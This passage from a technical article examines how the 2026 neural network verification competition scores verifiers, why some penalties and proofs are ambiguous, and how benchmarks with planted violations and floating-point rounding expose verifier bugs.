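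On safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct verdicts and 86 that the organisers penalised, for a total of 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270. Another tool, nnenum from Stony Brook University, gave 841 correct verdicts and 54 penalised ones, for a total of 8,410 − 8,100 = 310. The organisers penalised about 8.2% of NeuralSAT's answers, which is above the one-in-sixteen threshold, and about 6.0% of nnenum's, which is just below it.

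The organisers then divide each tool's total by the best total on the benchmark and multiply by 100, so that every benchmark carries equal weight. A negative total becomes zero, so NeuralSAT received no points for its −3,270 on safeNLP. If the 86 verdicts had scored nothing instead of −150 each, it would have received 89.2 points for safeNLP and 1814.7 overall, just ahead of PyRAT, which finished third with 1813.6. Third place therefore depended on those 86 verdicts, and it is not clear what was wrong with them.

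### What the penalties count

Ladner and colleagues count each tool's penalties under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The first two columns below give those counts, and the third breaks them down using the results for each benchmark.

| Tool | Penalties, 2026 | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, 294 on 16 other benchmarks |
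| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN, a set of image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, a Python successor to NNV, had no penalties. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench test the verifiers themselves, using problems with known or planted answers.

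The table is not a ranking by soundness, because its count includes errors that are not soundness failures. A false proof is a soundness failure, and a user who relies on it may deploy an unsafe network. A true report of a violation with a badly written counterexample is a nuisance, but it gives nobody false confidence. Each carries a 150-point penalty and adds one to the count.

Agate is the clearest case. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples because of a bug in the code that writes them out, so its 955 penalties mostly reflect how many violations it claimed. Agate also reported 254 proofs, but all of them were on benchmarks where the penalties pushed its total below zero, so it finished the competition with no points.

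The bug probably doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties, however. Agate had 18 penalties on the 21 cGAN instances, but other tools had proved at least eight of the 21. It had 15 on the 69 instances of the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, of which α,β-CROWN had proved 62, and one on NN4Sys, where α,β-CROWN had proved every instance. At least 14 of Agate's penalties must therefore be for instances that another tool had proved. If those proofs are sound, there was no violation to report, and fixing the output code would not have helped.

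The organisers' table of individual instances can be used to identify false alarms. For each instance, it lists the accepted verdict and each tool's running time, or a red cross if the tool was penalised. If the accepted verdict is unsat, a penalised tool must have claimed a violation that it couldn't support, because a claim to have proved the property would have counted as correct. ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu are false alarms of this kind, so they aren't evidence against its proofs.

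If the accepted verdict is sat, a cross can mean either that the tool reported a false proof or that it found the violation but submitted a bad counterexample. The cross replaces the running time, which might have helped tell the two cases apart.

NeuralSAT's crosses on safeNLP fall on instances of this ambiguous kind, but there are reasons to suspect that bad counterexamples caused them. The violations were easy to find. On one typical instance, SuperSimple's attack found one in 0.12 seconds and Bright found one in 0.09. A false proof would have required NeuralSAT's attack to miss such a violation and its bounds to be wrong as well. The organisers also tightened their check of counterexamples between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, while the reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for both years. An input that lay outside the permitted region by a rounding error could have passed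 the old check and failed the new one. This explanation would also account for nnenum's 54 penalties, but it remains a guess because Ladner and colleagues don't explain the penalties tool by tool.

ACT's seven penalties on dist_shift, the slanted-digit benchmark, are more worrying. ACT answered all 72 instances, and each of the 65 verdicts that the organisers accepted took between 2.1 and 2.5 seconds. It was right about the 64 properties that hold. Of the eight that have a counterexample, it received credit for one and a penalty for the other seven. If ACT submitted faulty counterexamples for those seven, the problem lies in its output. If it printed "unsat", it reported nearly every property in the benchmark as proved, and its 64 correct verdicts would deserve little credit. The result files that the organisers have put online should show which it was. This matters because ACT also produced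 the most surprising result of the 2026 competition.

### Two hundred proofs at about a second each

A verifier that falsely claims a proof is not penalized on a benchmark where nobody can find counterexamples. The vision transformer benchmark nearly guarantees this, because its proposers removed the images that their own attack had succeeded on.

In 2023, Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, reported 100% of the benchmark's properties as proved. Those verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of an external solver that Marabou relied on. The competition's procedure could not have revealed the problem, since the unsound verdicts looked like a very good result and no other tool had a counterexample.

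ACT's claim to have proved all 200 properties in 2026 raises the same worry. The tool, from the University of New South Wales, took about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per property, excluding startup time. α,β-CROWN needed more than a minute for some of its 123 proofs. Vibecheck proved 111 properties, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received the full 100 points and α,β-CROWN received 61.5.

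ACT's results on other benchmarks give some reason for doubt. It proved properties on ten of them, tying with α,β-CROWN on dist_shift and proving fewer on the other nine. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 to α,β-CROWN's 127, and on safeNLP 139 to 418. It would be odd for such a tool to settle every problem on one of the hardest benchmarks almost instantly. A quarter of ACT's 799 proofs come from this set of networks.

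The steady running time is also suspicious, but only weakly, because some methods do about the same amount of work whether a problem is hard or easy for others. On ReluSplitter, ACT took between 14 and 15 seconds on each of five related problems, while NeuralSAT's time rose from 25 to 113 seconds. But ACT's verdicts there agree with those of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, whose times on these problems barely changed either.

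ACT also guards against unsound bounds by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that the results lie inside the bounds it has computed. This would quickly catch a crude bug like the missing intercept described earlier, because the first sample would probably lie outside the bound. It would not reliably catch a bound that is wrong only in a small part of the region, or a mistake made after the bounds have been computed.

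It is also quite possible that all 200 properties are true, since the images had already survived one attack and the permitted changes are tiny. In that case, ACT's verdicts would all be correct even if the program had proved none of them. Ladner and colleagues report the result without comment, and whether ACT proved these properties remains an open question.

Only valid counterexamples to properties that ACT claims to have proved would settle the disagreement quickly. Each would turn 10 points into −150, so five would reduce ACT's total from 2,000 to 1,200, below α,β-CROWN's 1,230. A long search on the properties that only ACT has claimed to prove would be easy to run, since the competition's time limit would not apply. But a search that found nothing would leave the disagreement unresolved.

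The result made little difference to the ranking. Without ACT's entry, α,β-CROWN would have received 100 points for the benchmark instead of 61.5, and Vibecheck about 90 instead of 55.5. If ACT had received nothing for it, every tool would still have finished in the same place. The instance table may do more harm, because it gives "UNSAT" as the accepted verdict even for properties that only ACT claims to have proved. Someone who later used the table as an answer key would treat those verdicts as established facts. The same thing happens on a smaller scale on the CORA benchmark, where one property is labeled "UNSAT" because Bright returned that verdict after 4.7 seconds and no other tool reached one.

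### Violations that depend on the machine

The whole procedure relies on being able to tell whether a counterexample is valid. Checking one takes only a single run of the network, but in 2025 some inputs violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, as Wu (2025) explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the competition's mailing list. Computers round the results of calculations, and different hardware can round differently, so the same network may give slightly different outputs. If an output is very close to the limit in the specification, a difference in its last digits can decide whether there is a violation.

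The organisers responded by publishing two sets of results, one with no tolerance for such discrepancies and one with a small tolerance. The choice affected only fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV and nnenum, but it raised an awkward question about what the verdicts mean.

A tolerance can change the problem. The small network from earlier outputs y = |x| for x in [−1, 1]. If a violation means y ≥ 1.00005, there is none, because the largest possible output is 1, and a verifier that reports "unsat" is right. But if the organisers accept any input or output that misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, another tool can submit x = 1.00005. This input is outside the region by only 0.00005, so it is accepted, and its output of 1.00005 meets the condition for a violation. Both tools then seem to be right, though they contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues recognise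 that such rules, which earlier competitions used, could in principle have this effect.

For 2026 the organisers therefore removed the tolerance on inputs. A submitted input must lie exactly within the region, so x = 1.00005 would now earn a penalty. The organisers run the network on the input using fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and related software, and they ignore the output the tool reported. If the computed output meets the violation condition exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported the property as proved loses 150 points.

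If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class called "correct with tolerance". The tool that submitted it still gets its 10 points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof. In the example, x = 1 falls into this class because it is a permitted input and its output of 1 is only 0.00005 short, so the tool that submits it gets full marks for a violation that doesn't exist. The organisers accept this because a genuine counterexample may also fall just short when ONNX Runtime does the calculation, and it would be harsh to deduct 150 points from the tool for that.

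The new rule makes the check repeatable, but the result still depends on the machine. Each team chooses one of several types of computer for its tool, and the organisers check its counterexamples on that computer's processor. In 2026 ten teams chose a machine with a graphics card and three chose one without. The organisers could in principle classify the same borderline input differently for two teams. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed setup can give "an implementation-independent notion of validity" for such cases.

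At least one contradiction of this kind seems to have occurred in 2026, on the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in the extended track. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each must have reported a violation of at least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. None of the three tools received a penalty.

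Under the published rules, the extra counterexample must have been "correct with tolerance", because α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if it were exact, and the other tool would have lost 150 points if it were invalid. This suggests that the output comes within 0.0001 of the limit without reaching it, in which case α,β-CROWN's proof is right. But the network may cross the limit by a margin too small to show up in the organisers' calculation. The published counts don't identify the instance, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct. On every other benchmark, the highest number of proofs by any tool and the highest number of counterexamples by any tool add up to no more than the number of instances, so the counts alone don't show that any tools contradicted each other.

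The tolerance makes the competition poorly suited to detecting rounding errors, even when another tool has found the right input. If a verifier's arithmetic is slightly off, its false proofs will tend to involve properties that fail by a very small margin. Competitors' counterexamples to these properties are the most likely to fall in the class for which no tool receives a penalty.

### How much a clean record is worth

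SobolBox bases its unsat verdicts on sampling rather than proof. On ACAS Xu in 2026, it returned 115 unsat verdicts, found 42 of the 47 violations and received no penalty. It scored 84.4 points, more than ACT or n2v. It also got full marks on LinearizeNN, with 59 unsat verdicts, and on TLLVerifyBench, a set of two-input networks, with 20.

Across the regular track, the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it twice. A program that proves nothing can evidently get credit for many "proofs", as long as most of the properties it reports as true are true and it searches competently for violations in the rest. This is the strongest reason not to treat a low penalty count as evidence that a verifier's bounds are sound.

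α,β-CROWN's single penalty against 1,982 accepted proofs is still impressive, but the number of proofs exaggerates how severely the competition has tested it. For the organisers to catch a false proof, a counterexample has to exist and α,β-CROWN's own attack has to miss it. Then another tool has to find the counterexample in time, and the violation has to be large enough to pass the exact check.

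The second and third of these conditions rarely hold together, because α,β-CROWN is also the best tool in the competition at finding counterexamples. On the regular track in 2026 it found 1,182, compared with 1,161 for Vibecheck and 1,093 for PyRAT. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers it found 36, Vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one and the other tools found none. In at least 13 of those 36 cases, only α,β-CROWN found a counterexample. That counterexample would have exposed any other tool that falsely reported the property as proved, but no other tool had one that would have exposed the same mistake by α,β-CROWN.

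Outside SoundnessBench, the regular-track results point to only two cases in which a rival found a violation that α,β-CROWN had missed. One is the certified-training property that Vibecheck refuted in 4.2 seconds, on which α,β-CROWN gave no verdict. The other is on TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38. There may be a few more, since two tools can find equal numbers of violations on different instances. α,β-CROWN lost no points on either case, which is reassuring, but a handful of instances is too few to test nearly two thousand proofs well.

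The competition gives much better evidence about the earlier stages of a verifier's work. On safeNLP, 662 of the 1,080 instances have a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN reached an accepted verdict on all 1,080. A tool that misread the specification, analysed the wrong region or converted the network incorrectly would probably submit invalid counterexamples or miss violations that other tools found. Over several hundred such instances, it would almost certainly have lost points. So for the file formats and network types in these benchmarks, a clean record is a good reason to think that a tool is at least analysing the right problem.

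Errors in a verifier's relaxations or its bookkeeping of splits matter only after its attack has failed to find a violation. Testing for these errors requires problems with a violation that the tester knows about but the tool's attack can't find. Such problems rarely turn up by chance in ordinary benchmarks, so researchers have to build them.

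## Tests with known answers, and the bugs they exposed

SoundnessBench is a set of small networks that researchers trained to make a mistake at a chosen point. SAT ReLU is a set of logic puzzles with known solutions, rewritten as networks. In both, the tester knows the right verdict before running any verifier, so a false proof can't be mistaken for a breakthrough. SoundnessBench has exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

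### Planting a violation

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) start from 20 random inputs with random labels for each network and draw a box around each input. In ten of the boxes, they pick a point near a corner, where every input value has moved by at least 98% of the permitted amount, and train the network to mislabel that point. The other ten boxes have no planted violation, so a developer can't assume that every property in the benchmark is false.

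The network has to be wrong at the planted points and right wherever an attack is likely to look, and these two aims conflict. For each planted point, the training loss includes the term

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the correct and the incorrect label at that point. The term falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01. The usual classification loss would go on widening the lead, and a wide lead makes the mistake easier to find.

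To make the network right elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues begin each pass through the data by attacking every box, then train the network to be correct at the worst inputs they find. Correcting only the newest inputs tends to undo earlier corrections, so they train on the inputs from the last 300 passes together. On four networks with a single convolutional layer, no planted violation stayed hidden when training used only the latest attack or the latest ten. With 300, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten stayed hidden, depending on the network. Without the 0.01 cap, the average was never above 1.2.

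A counterexample is "hidden" if strong attacks fail to find it. The training attack followed gradients from up to 150 random starting points for 150 steps each. The final check used 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and then AutoAttack, a standard package that combines several attack methods. These attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the 260 boxes with a planted violation. Zhou and colleagues discarded those boxes, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks of nine designs.

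The hidden counterexamples occupy very small regions. On one network where each input value could move by 0.5, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 away from the hidden counterexample.

### Three verifiers with false proofs

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per property. They tested the version of α,β-CROWN that its team had prepared for the 2024 competition. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the percentages they report. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it shows results for the mode that splits on hidden units.

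| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU (16) | 137 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling (4) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh (2) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid (2) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer (2) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | unsupported | unsupported |

Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped functions used in place of the ReLU. When the tools split on inputs instead of hidden units, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT gave four, all on the same two average-pooling networks.

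Some of the zeros are weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a tool that can't prove anything about a network won't prove anything false about it. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none of the 40 average-pooling properties that had no planted violation, and α,β-CROWN likewise proved nothing on the Tanh networks and the transformers. α,β-CROWN's record on plain ReLU networks is stronger evidence, because there it proved between 17.5% and 55% of the properties without a planted violation, depending on the design, and none of the 137 false ones.

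Whenever a tool gave false proofs, it also seemed to be far ahead of its rivals. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs for 75% of the ordinary average-pooling properties, while the other tools reported none. Marabou 2023 reported proofs for all the ordinary transformer properties and half of the Tanh ones, and the other tools again reported none. Without the planted violations, these leads would have looked like the result of better technology. ACT's 200 transformer proofs looked the same way in 2026. A large lead is only a reason to check, though, because a better method would also produce one.

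### The average-pooling bug

Zhou and colleagues traced the false proofs of both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to the way the auto_LiRPA library handled average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each small window of values with their mean. The library assumed that the stride, the distance the window moves each time, always equaled the window's width, so that the windows lay side by side. When the stride and width differed, as they do when windows overlap, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning.

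Three inputs are enough to show how such an assumption can do damage. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ lie in [−1, 1], with a window of two values and a stride of one. The two means are (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₂ + x₃)/2, and their sum is

x₁/2 + x₂ + x₃/2,

which reaches 2 when all three inputs are 1. A program that expects no overlap might count x₂ in the first window only. It would then get x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₃/2, conclude that the sum never exceeds 1.5, and report a false proof for any limit between 1.5 and 2. (This is an illustration of the type of error, not auto_LiRPA's actual code.)

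Average pooling is a linear operation, so CROWN needs no relaxation for it and the bounds should be exact. The bug probably survived partly because it was in the routine part of the program, and partly because PyTorch sets the stride equal to the window's width by default.

The finding also confirms that NeuralSAT gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, so its proofs can't count as independent confirmation of α,β-CROWN's. Both tools gave the same wrong results on these networks.

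Zhou and colleagues passed their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect that its bug comes from how it interacts with a part of Gurobi, but nobody has found the specific cause. The 2024 version produced no proofs, true or false, on the Tanh networks, and it no longer supports the transformers. The bug may be gone, or these tests may no longer be able to trigger it.

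A bug in a verifier is easier to find with a small failing example. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) repeatedly shrinks a network while the verifier still gets it wrong. When two verifiers disagree, it runs the network on the counterexample that one of them supplied to determine which is at fault. With SoundnessBench, a developer can check the verifier's answer against the planted counterexample, so no second verifier is needed.

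### How large a bug has to be

The bug showed up on two of the 26 networks. The faulty code gave no false proofs on a third average-pooling network, which had ten hidden counterexamples, and the fourth had no hidden counterexamples left to expose the bug. So a verifier can have a serious bug and still pass most of the benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues measured this by deliberately damaging α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four plain ReLU networks with 36 hidden counterexamples. In one experiment they shrank the input box, and every bound on the hidden units, towards the values at the box's centre. The counterexamples are so close to the box's corners that shrinking it by 3% leaves all of them outside. Yet neither tool reported a false proof until the shrinkage reached 26% on the most sensitive network and almost half on the least sensitive, so a verifier that checked a box a quarter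 too small would have passed the test.

In the other experiment, the damaged program discarded a random share of the new cases each time it split the problem. It produced no false proofs until it was discarding 38% of them, and on some networks none until 44% or 45%. A program that lost a third of its new cases at each split would therefore also have passed this test.

Some arithmetic shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose each split makes two cases, the program loses a share β of them, and it manages to prove a share p of the rest. Each case then leaves behind an average of

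2(1 − β)(1 − p)

unfinished cases. The program reports success when its list is empty, and the list shrinks only if this number is below 1. With β = 0.1, the program has to prove more than 44% of the remaining cases at each step. With β = 0.4 it needs only about 17%, and above β = 0.5 the list tends to empty without any proofs at all. The test therefore noticed the damage only when the lost cases were doing most of the verifier's work.

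The verifier is likely to lose the planted point, since with β = 0.1 the case that contains it has only about a 12% chance of surviving 20 splits. But the verifier can't finish the rest of the box in 100 seconds, so it returns "unknown" and the bug goes undetected. Training a network to resist attack has apparently also made it hard to verify. This kind of test would work best on networks that the verifier can nearly verify, and longer time limits should help too.

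### Logic formulas as networks

The answers in SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, are known from the satisfiability of logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. According to Ladner and colleagues, Manino randomly generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs.

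Here is one way to build such a network, for two variables a and b, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The formula has four clauses, and each gets a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

| Clause | Hidden unit |
|---|---|
| a or b | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| not a, or b | ReLU(a − b) |
| a, or not b | ReLU(b − a) |
| not a, or not b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |

The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these four units, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if all the clauses are true. Each of the four possible assignments makes exactly one clause false and gives y₁ = 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If we delete the last clause, a = b = 1 satisfies the remaining three and gives y₁ = 1.

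A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and here that matters. At a = b = 0.5 all four units output 0, so y₁ = 1 even though the formula has no solution. The second output rules out such inputs. For each variable x it adds

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. At a = b = 0.5 this gives y₂ = 1. The specification asks for an input with both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and there is none, so the right verdict is "unsat". A verifier that mishandled the second condition would report a violation at the midpoint, which the organisers' check would reject.

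One half of the benchmark uses unsatisfiable formulas to expose false alarms, and the other uses satisfiable formulas to expose false proofs, which works only if the verifier's attack doesn't find a solution first.

### The 2026 results

The competition's version of SoundnessBench, which differs from the original, has two networks and 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues report these main results on the two benchmarks.

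| Tool | SAT ReLU: proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | SoundnessBench: proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 | did not enter | – | – |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
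| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN's penalty on SoundnessBench was for an invalid counterexample and not for a false proof. The organisers' table of instances doesn't say so directly, but the rules leave no other explanation. On the instance in question no other tool gave an answer, and the table shows a question mark as the accepted verdict. If α,β-CROWN had reported a proof, nobody would have refuted it, and the organisers would have credited it with 10 points. It must therefore have reported a violation that failed their check. This kind of error doesn't cast doubt on its proofs.

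NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret. All of them were on instances where another tool had a valid counterexample, so they are as ambiguous as its penalties on safeNLP. The ambiguity would be worth resolving because NeuralSAT uses auto_LiRPA. The two networks contain only fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers plus some reshaping, so a false proof on either could indicate a fault in the most heavily used part of that library.

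SuperSimple's 14 penalties on SAT ReLU raise the same question, since its proofs also come directly from auto_LiRPA, but faulty counterexamples are the more likely explanation. In these networks only inputs that are exactly 0 or 1 count as solutions, and a gradient-based attack will often stop close to such a point without reaching it. α,β-CROWN's perfect score can't show which explanation is right, because it found a valid counterexample for every satisfiable formula within 0.4 seconds, so it didn't need to rely on its bounds.

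That speed also limits how well SAT ReLU tests soundness. NNV and n2v proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas but found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable ones. A tool has little chance to produce a false proof when solutions are this easy to find. The benchmark is better evidence on false alarms. No tool, not even Agate, reported a violation on an unsatisfiable formula.

### A test from the tool's own team

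The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed SoundnessBench for the competition, was also involved in the original research. Huan Zhang co-wrote the paper, as did Keyi Shen, whom Kaulen and colleagues list as a member of the 2025 team.

The original results showed that the team's own verifier was unsound and led to a repair, so they are more credible than if the same team had reported no bugs. It would be unfair to dismiss them over this conflict of interest. The conflict matters more in the competition, where a developer who sets the test knows how the violations were planted and which kinds of layer the networks contain.

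The 2026 competition version of SoundnessBench leaves out average pooling, Tanh and attention, the features that triggered every false proof in the original experiments, so it could not have caught any of the bugs behind those proofs. The proposers chose simple layers so that most verifiers could take part, which is a reasonable aim for a competition.

α,β-CROWN also found nearly all the planted violations. Its counterexamples mostly took between 20 and 30 seconds, a long time compared with the second or less that it needed for its proofs, which suggests a deliberately thorough search. In the original experiments it had found at most a quarter of the hidden counterexamples on any of the plain ReLU designs. Whether the attack has improved or the new violations are easier to find, the effect is the same: the attack answers the question, and the test says little about the bounds. Even the properties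 that hold are easy, as SuperSimple proved 11 of the 14 without any splitting.

Developers can adapt their tools to any public benchmark in this way. SobolBox, for example, has a special search for benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, which suits SAT ReLU. Competitors choose their tools' settings before the organisers release the final test sets, so they can't memorise the answers, but they can still prepare for a familiar type of problem. A better attack helps users who want to find violations, but someone then has to train new networks against it to keep the soundness test working, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

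Scoring against the planted answers would also help, because in 2026 a false proof on SoundnessBench would have earned points if no competitor had found the violation.

### Checking the bounds directly

Some methods, such as ACT's, can find unsound bounds without a planted violation. ACT compares values from sampled runs with the computed bounds, and a value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug. Ladner and colleagues credit this comparison to Liu and Sui (2026), *Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency*.

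Sampling can expose a bug whether the property under test is true or false, so there is no need to wait for a wrong verdict. The program with the missing intercept gives the right verdict on some properties, and a benchmark of known answers would not reveal the bug on those, but almost any sample does. In the average-pooling example, about one random input in 96 gives a sum above the false limit of 1.5, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly be enough.

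Random sampling becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows. For example, if a layer adds 25 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a faulty program multiplies the sum by 0.9, the program will report an upper limit of 22.5 when the true maximum is 25. A random sample exceeds 22.5 only if almost all of the inputs are near 1, which has a probability of about 2 in 10²³.

A tester is far more likely to catch the bug by comparing the sample with the linear bound instead of the final limit. The faulty program's upper bound on the sum is 0.9(x₁ + … + x₂₅), which is too low whenever the sum is positive, as it is for half of all inputs. CROWN already computes such a linear formula before turning it into a number, so the better check takes little extra computation.

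Proving that a bounding rule is sound excludes errors that sampling can miss, as long as the proof covers the case in question. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a small programming language in which developers write down how their verifier bounds each type of layer, so that an automatic procedure can try to prove the rules sound. The paper tests this procedure by making random changes to existing verifiers' rules for every operation they support, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. The procedure detected all the unsound rules, usually in less than a second for the simpler operations.

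*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind called ProveSound. If it fails to prove a rule, it returns values that can be used to build a test case, a network that breaks the rule. If it succeeds, the proof covers every network up to a given size instead of 26 examples.

However, the proof applies to the rule as the developer wrote it in the special language, while α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary PyTorch code. The rule "take the mean of the values in the window" is correct, but auto_LiRPA assigned the wrong values to windows. A proof of the rule would probably not have revealed that error.

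### Which parts failed

The documented faults fall in different parts of the verifiers, and only two of them produced false proofs.

| Faulty part | Tools | Effect | Cause | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds for average pooling | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, through auto_LiRPA | False proofs | Wrong assumption about the stride | Yes |
| Link to an external solver (suspected) | Marabou 2023 | False proofs | Unknown | Unclear |
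| Code that writes out counterexamples | Agate | Organisers rejected its counterexamples | Last-minute bug | Yes |
| Attack, or the output of its result | α,β-CROWN, on one instance in 2026 | Invalid counterexample | Unknown | Unclear |

This table lists no bugs in the bookkeeping of splits, but that is weak evidence that the bookkeeping is reliable. SoundnessBench couldn't detect a program that lost a third of its cases, and a more realistic bug might lose one case in a million. The table also lists no bugs in file parsers or network conversion, which is stronger evidence of reliability because ordinary benchmarks test those stages well.

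### What happened to the earlier guarantees

Fixing a verifier does not correct the guarantees people have already published with it. The report on the 2023 competition did issue a correction for Marabou, noting that its transformer proofs were unsound. Zhou and colleagues describe the fix for the average-pooling bug but don't mention anyone withdrawing or rechecking earlier results.

The bug may well have affected few results. A guarantee is at risk only if the network has average pooling with a stride different from the window's width and the verifier used a version of auto_LiRPA from before the repair. The organisers' overview of the 2026 benchmarks mentions max pooling in several networks and average pooling in none, so the bug is unlikely to have affected the competition's results.

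A short program could read the stride and the window's width from each network file and pick out the networks at risk. Their owners could then run the repaired verifier on them again to find the exceptions. This works only if the researchers kept the network and recorded which version of the library they used. If they did neither, a reader cannot tell whether the bug affected the published figure.

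## Why rounding separates the proof from the deployed network

A verifier can report a false proof even if its code has no bugs. The theorems behind bound propagation concern real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits, but a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes the rounding a verifier does when it computes its bounds from the rounding the network does when it runs.

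### Numbers with gaps between them

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. Single precision, the 32-bit format that PyTorch uses by default, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53, or about 16 decimal digits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Just above 1, single-precision numbers are about 0.0000001 apart. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216, they are 2 apart, so the format cannot store 16,777,217.

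This can make even a simple sum depend on the precision. An example is 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Under the usual rule for ties, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero. That number is 2^24, so the subtraction gives 0. In double precision, the gaps between numbers of this size are far smaller than 1, and 2^24 + 1 is represented exactly, so the answer is 1.

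The order of the additions matters too. In double precision the gaps reach 2 at 2^53, and the same three numbers can have two different sums:

- (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, because the machine rounds away each 1 as it arrives.
- (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives 2^53 + 2, because the two 1s first make a 2, which is large enough to survive.

Each unit in a neural network adds up weighted values from the previous layer, often hundreds or thousands of them. The network file lists the weights but doesn't fix the order of the additions. A graphics processor divides a sum among many threads and then combines the partial results. According to *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers' libraries reorder sums and merge operations, and thread scheduling can change the result between two runs on the same processor. Szász and colleagues note that the order can also depend on how many inputs the network processes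 at once. The same network can therefore have several possible outputs for the same input.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound 1 + 1 + 2^53, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step. In the order (1 + 1) + 2^53 nothing needs rounding, so the interval is the single point 2^53 + 2, the true sum. But a machine that computes (2^53 + 1) + 1 outputs 2^53, which lies outside the interval.

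Szász and colleagues use this example to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds enclose every output the deployed network can produce in floating-point arithmetic. The interval above meets the first definition but not the second. More precision in the verifier wouldn't help, because a verifier with exact arithmetic would also return 2^53 + 2.

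The proofs deal with the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers, which every network contains in some form. The first result is that if the verifier adds in the same order and precision as the machine, its interval always encloses the machine's answer, because rounding down and rounding up give lower and upper bounds on the machine's own rounding. Interval arithmetic is thus practically sound for a machine that adds in a known, fixed order.

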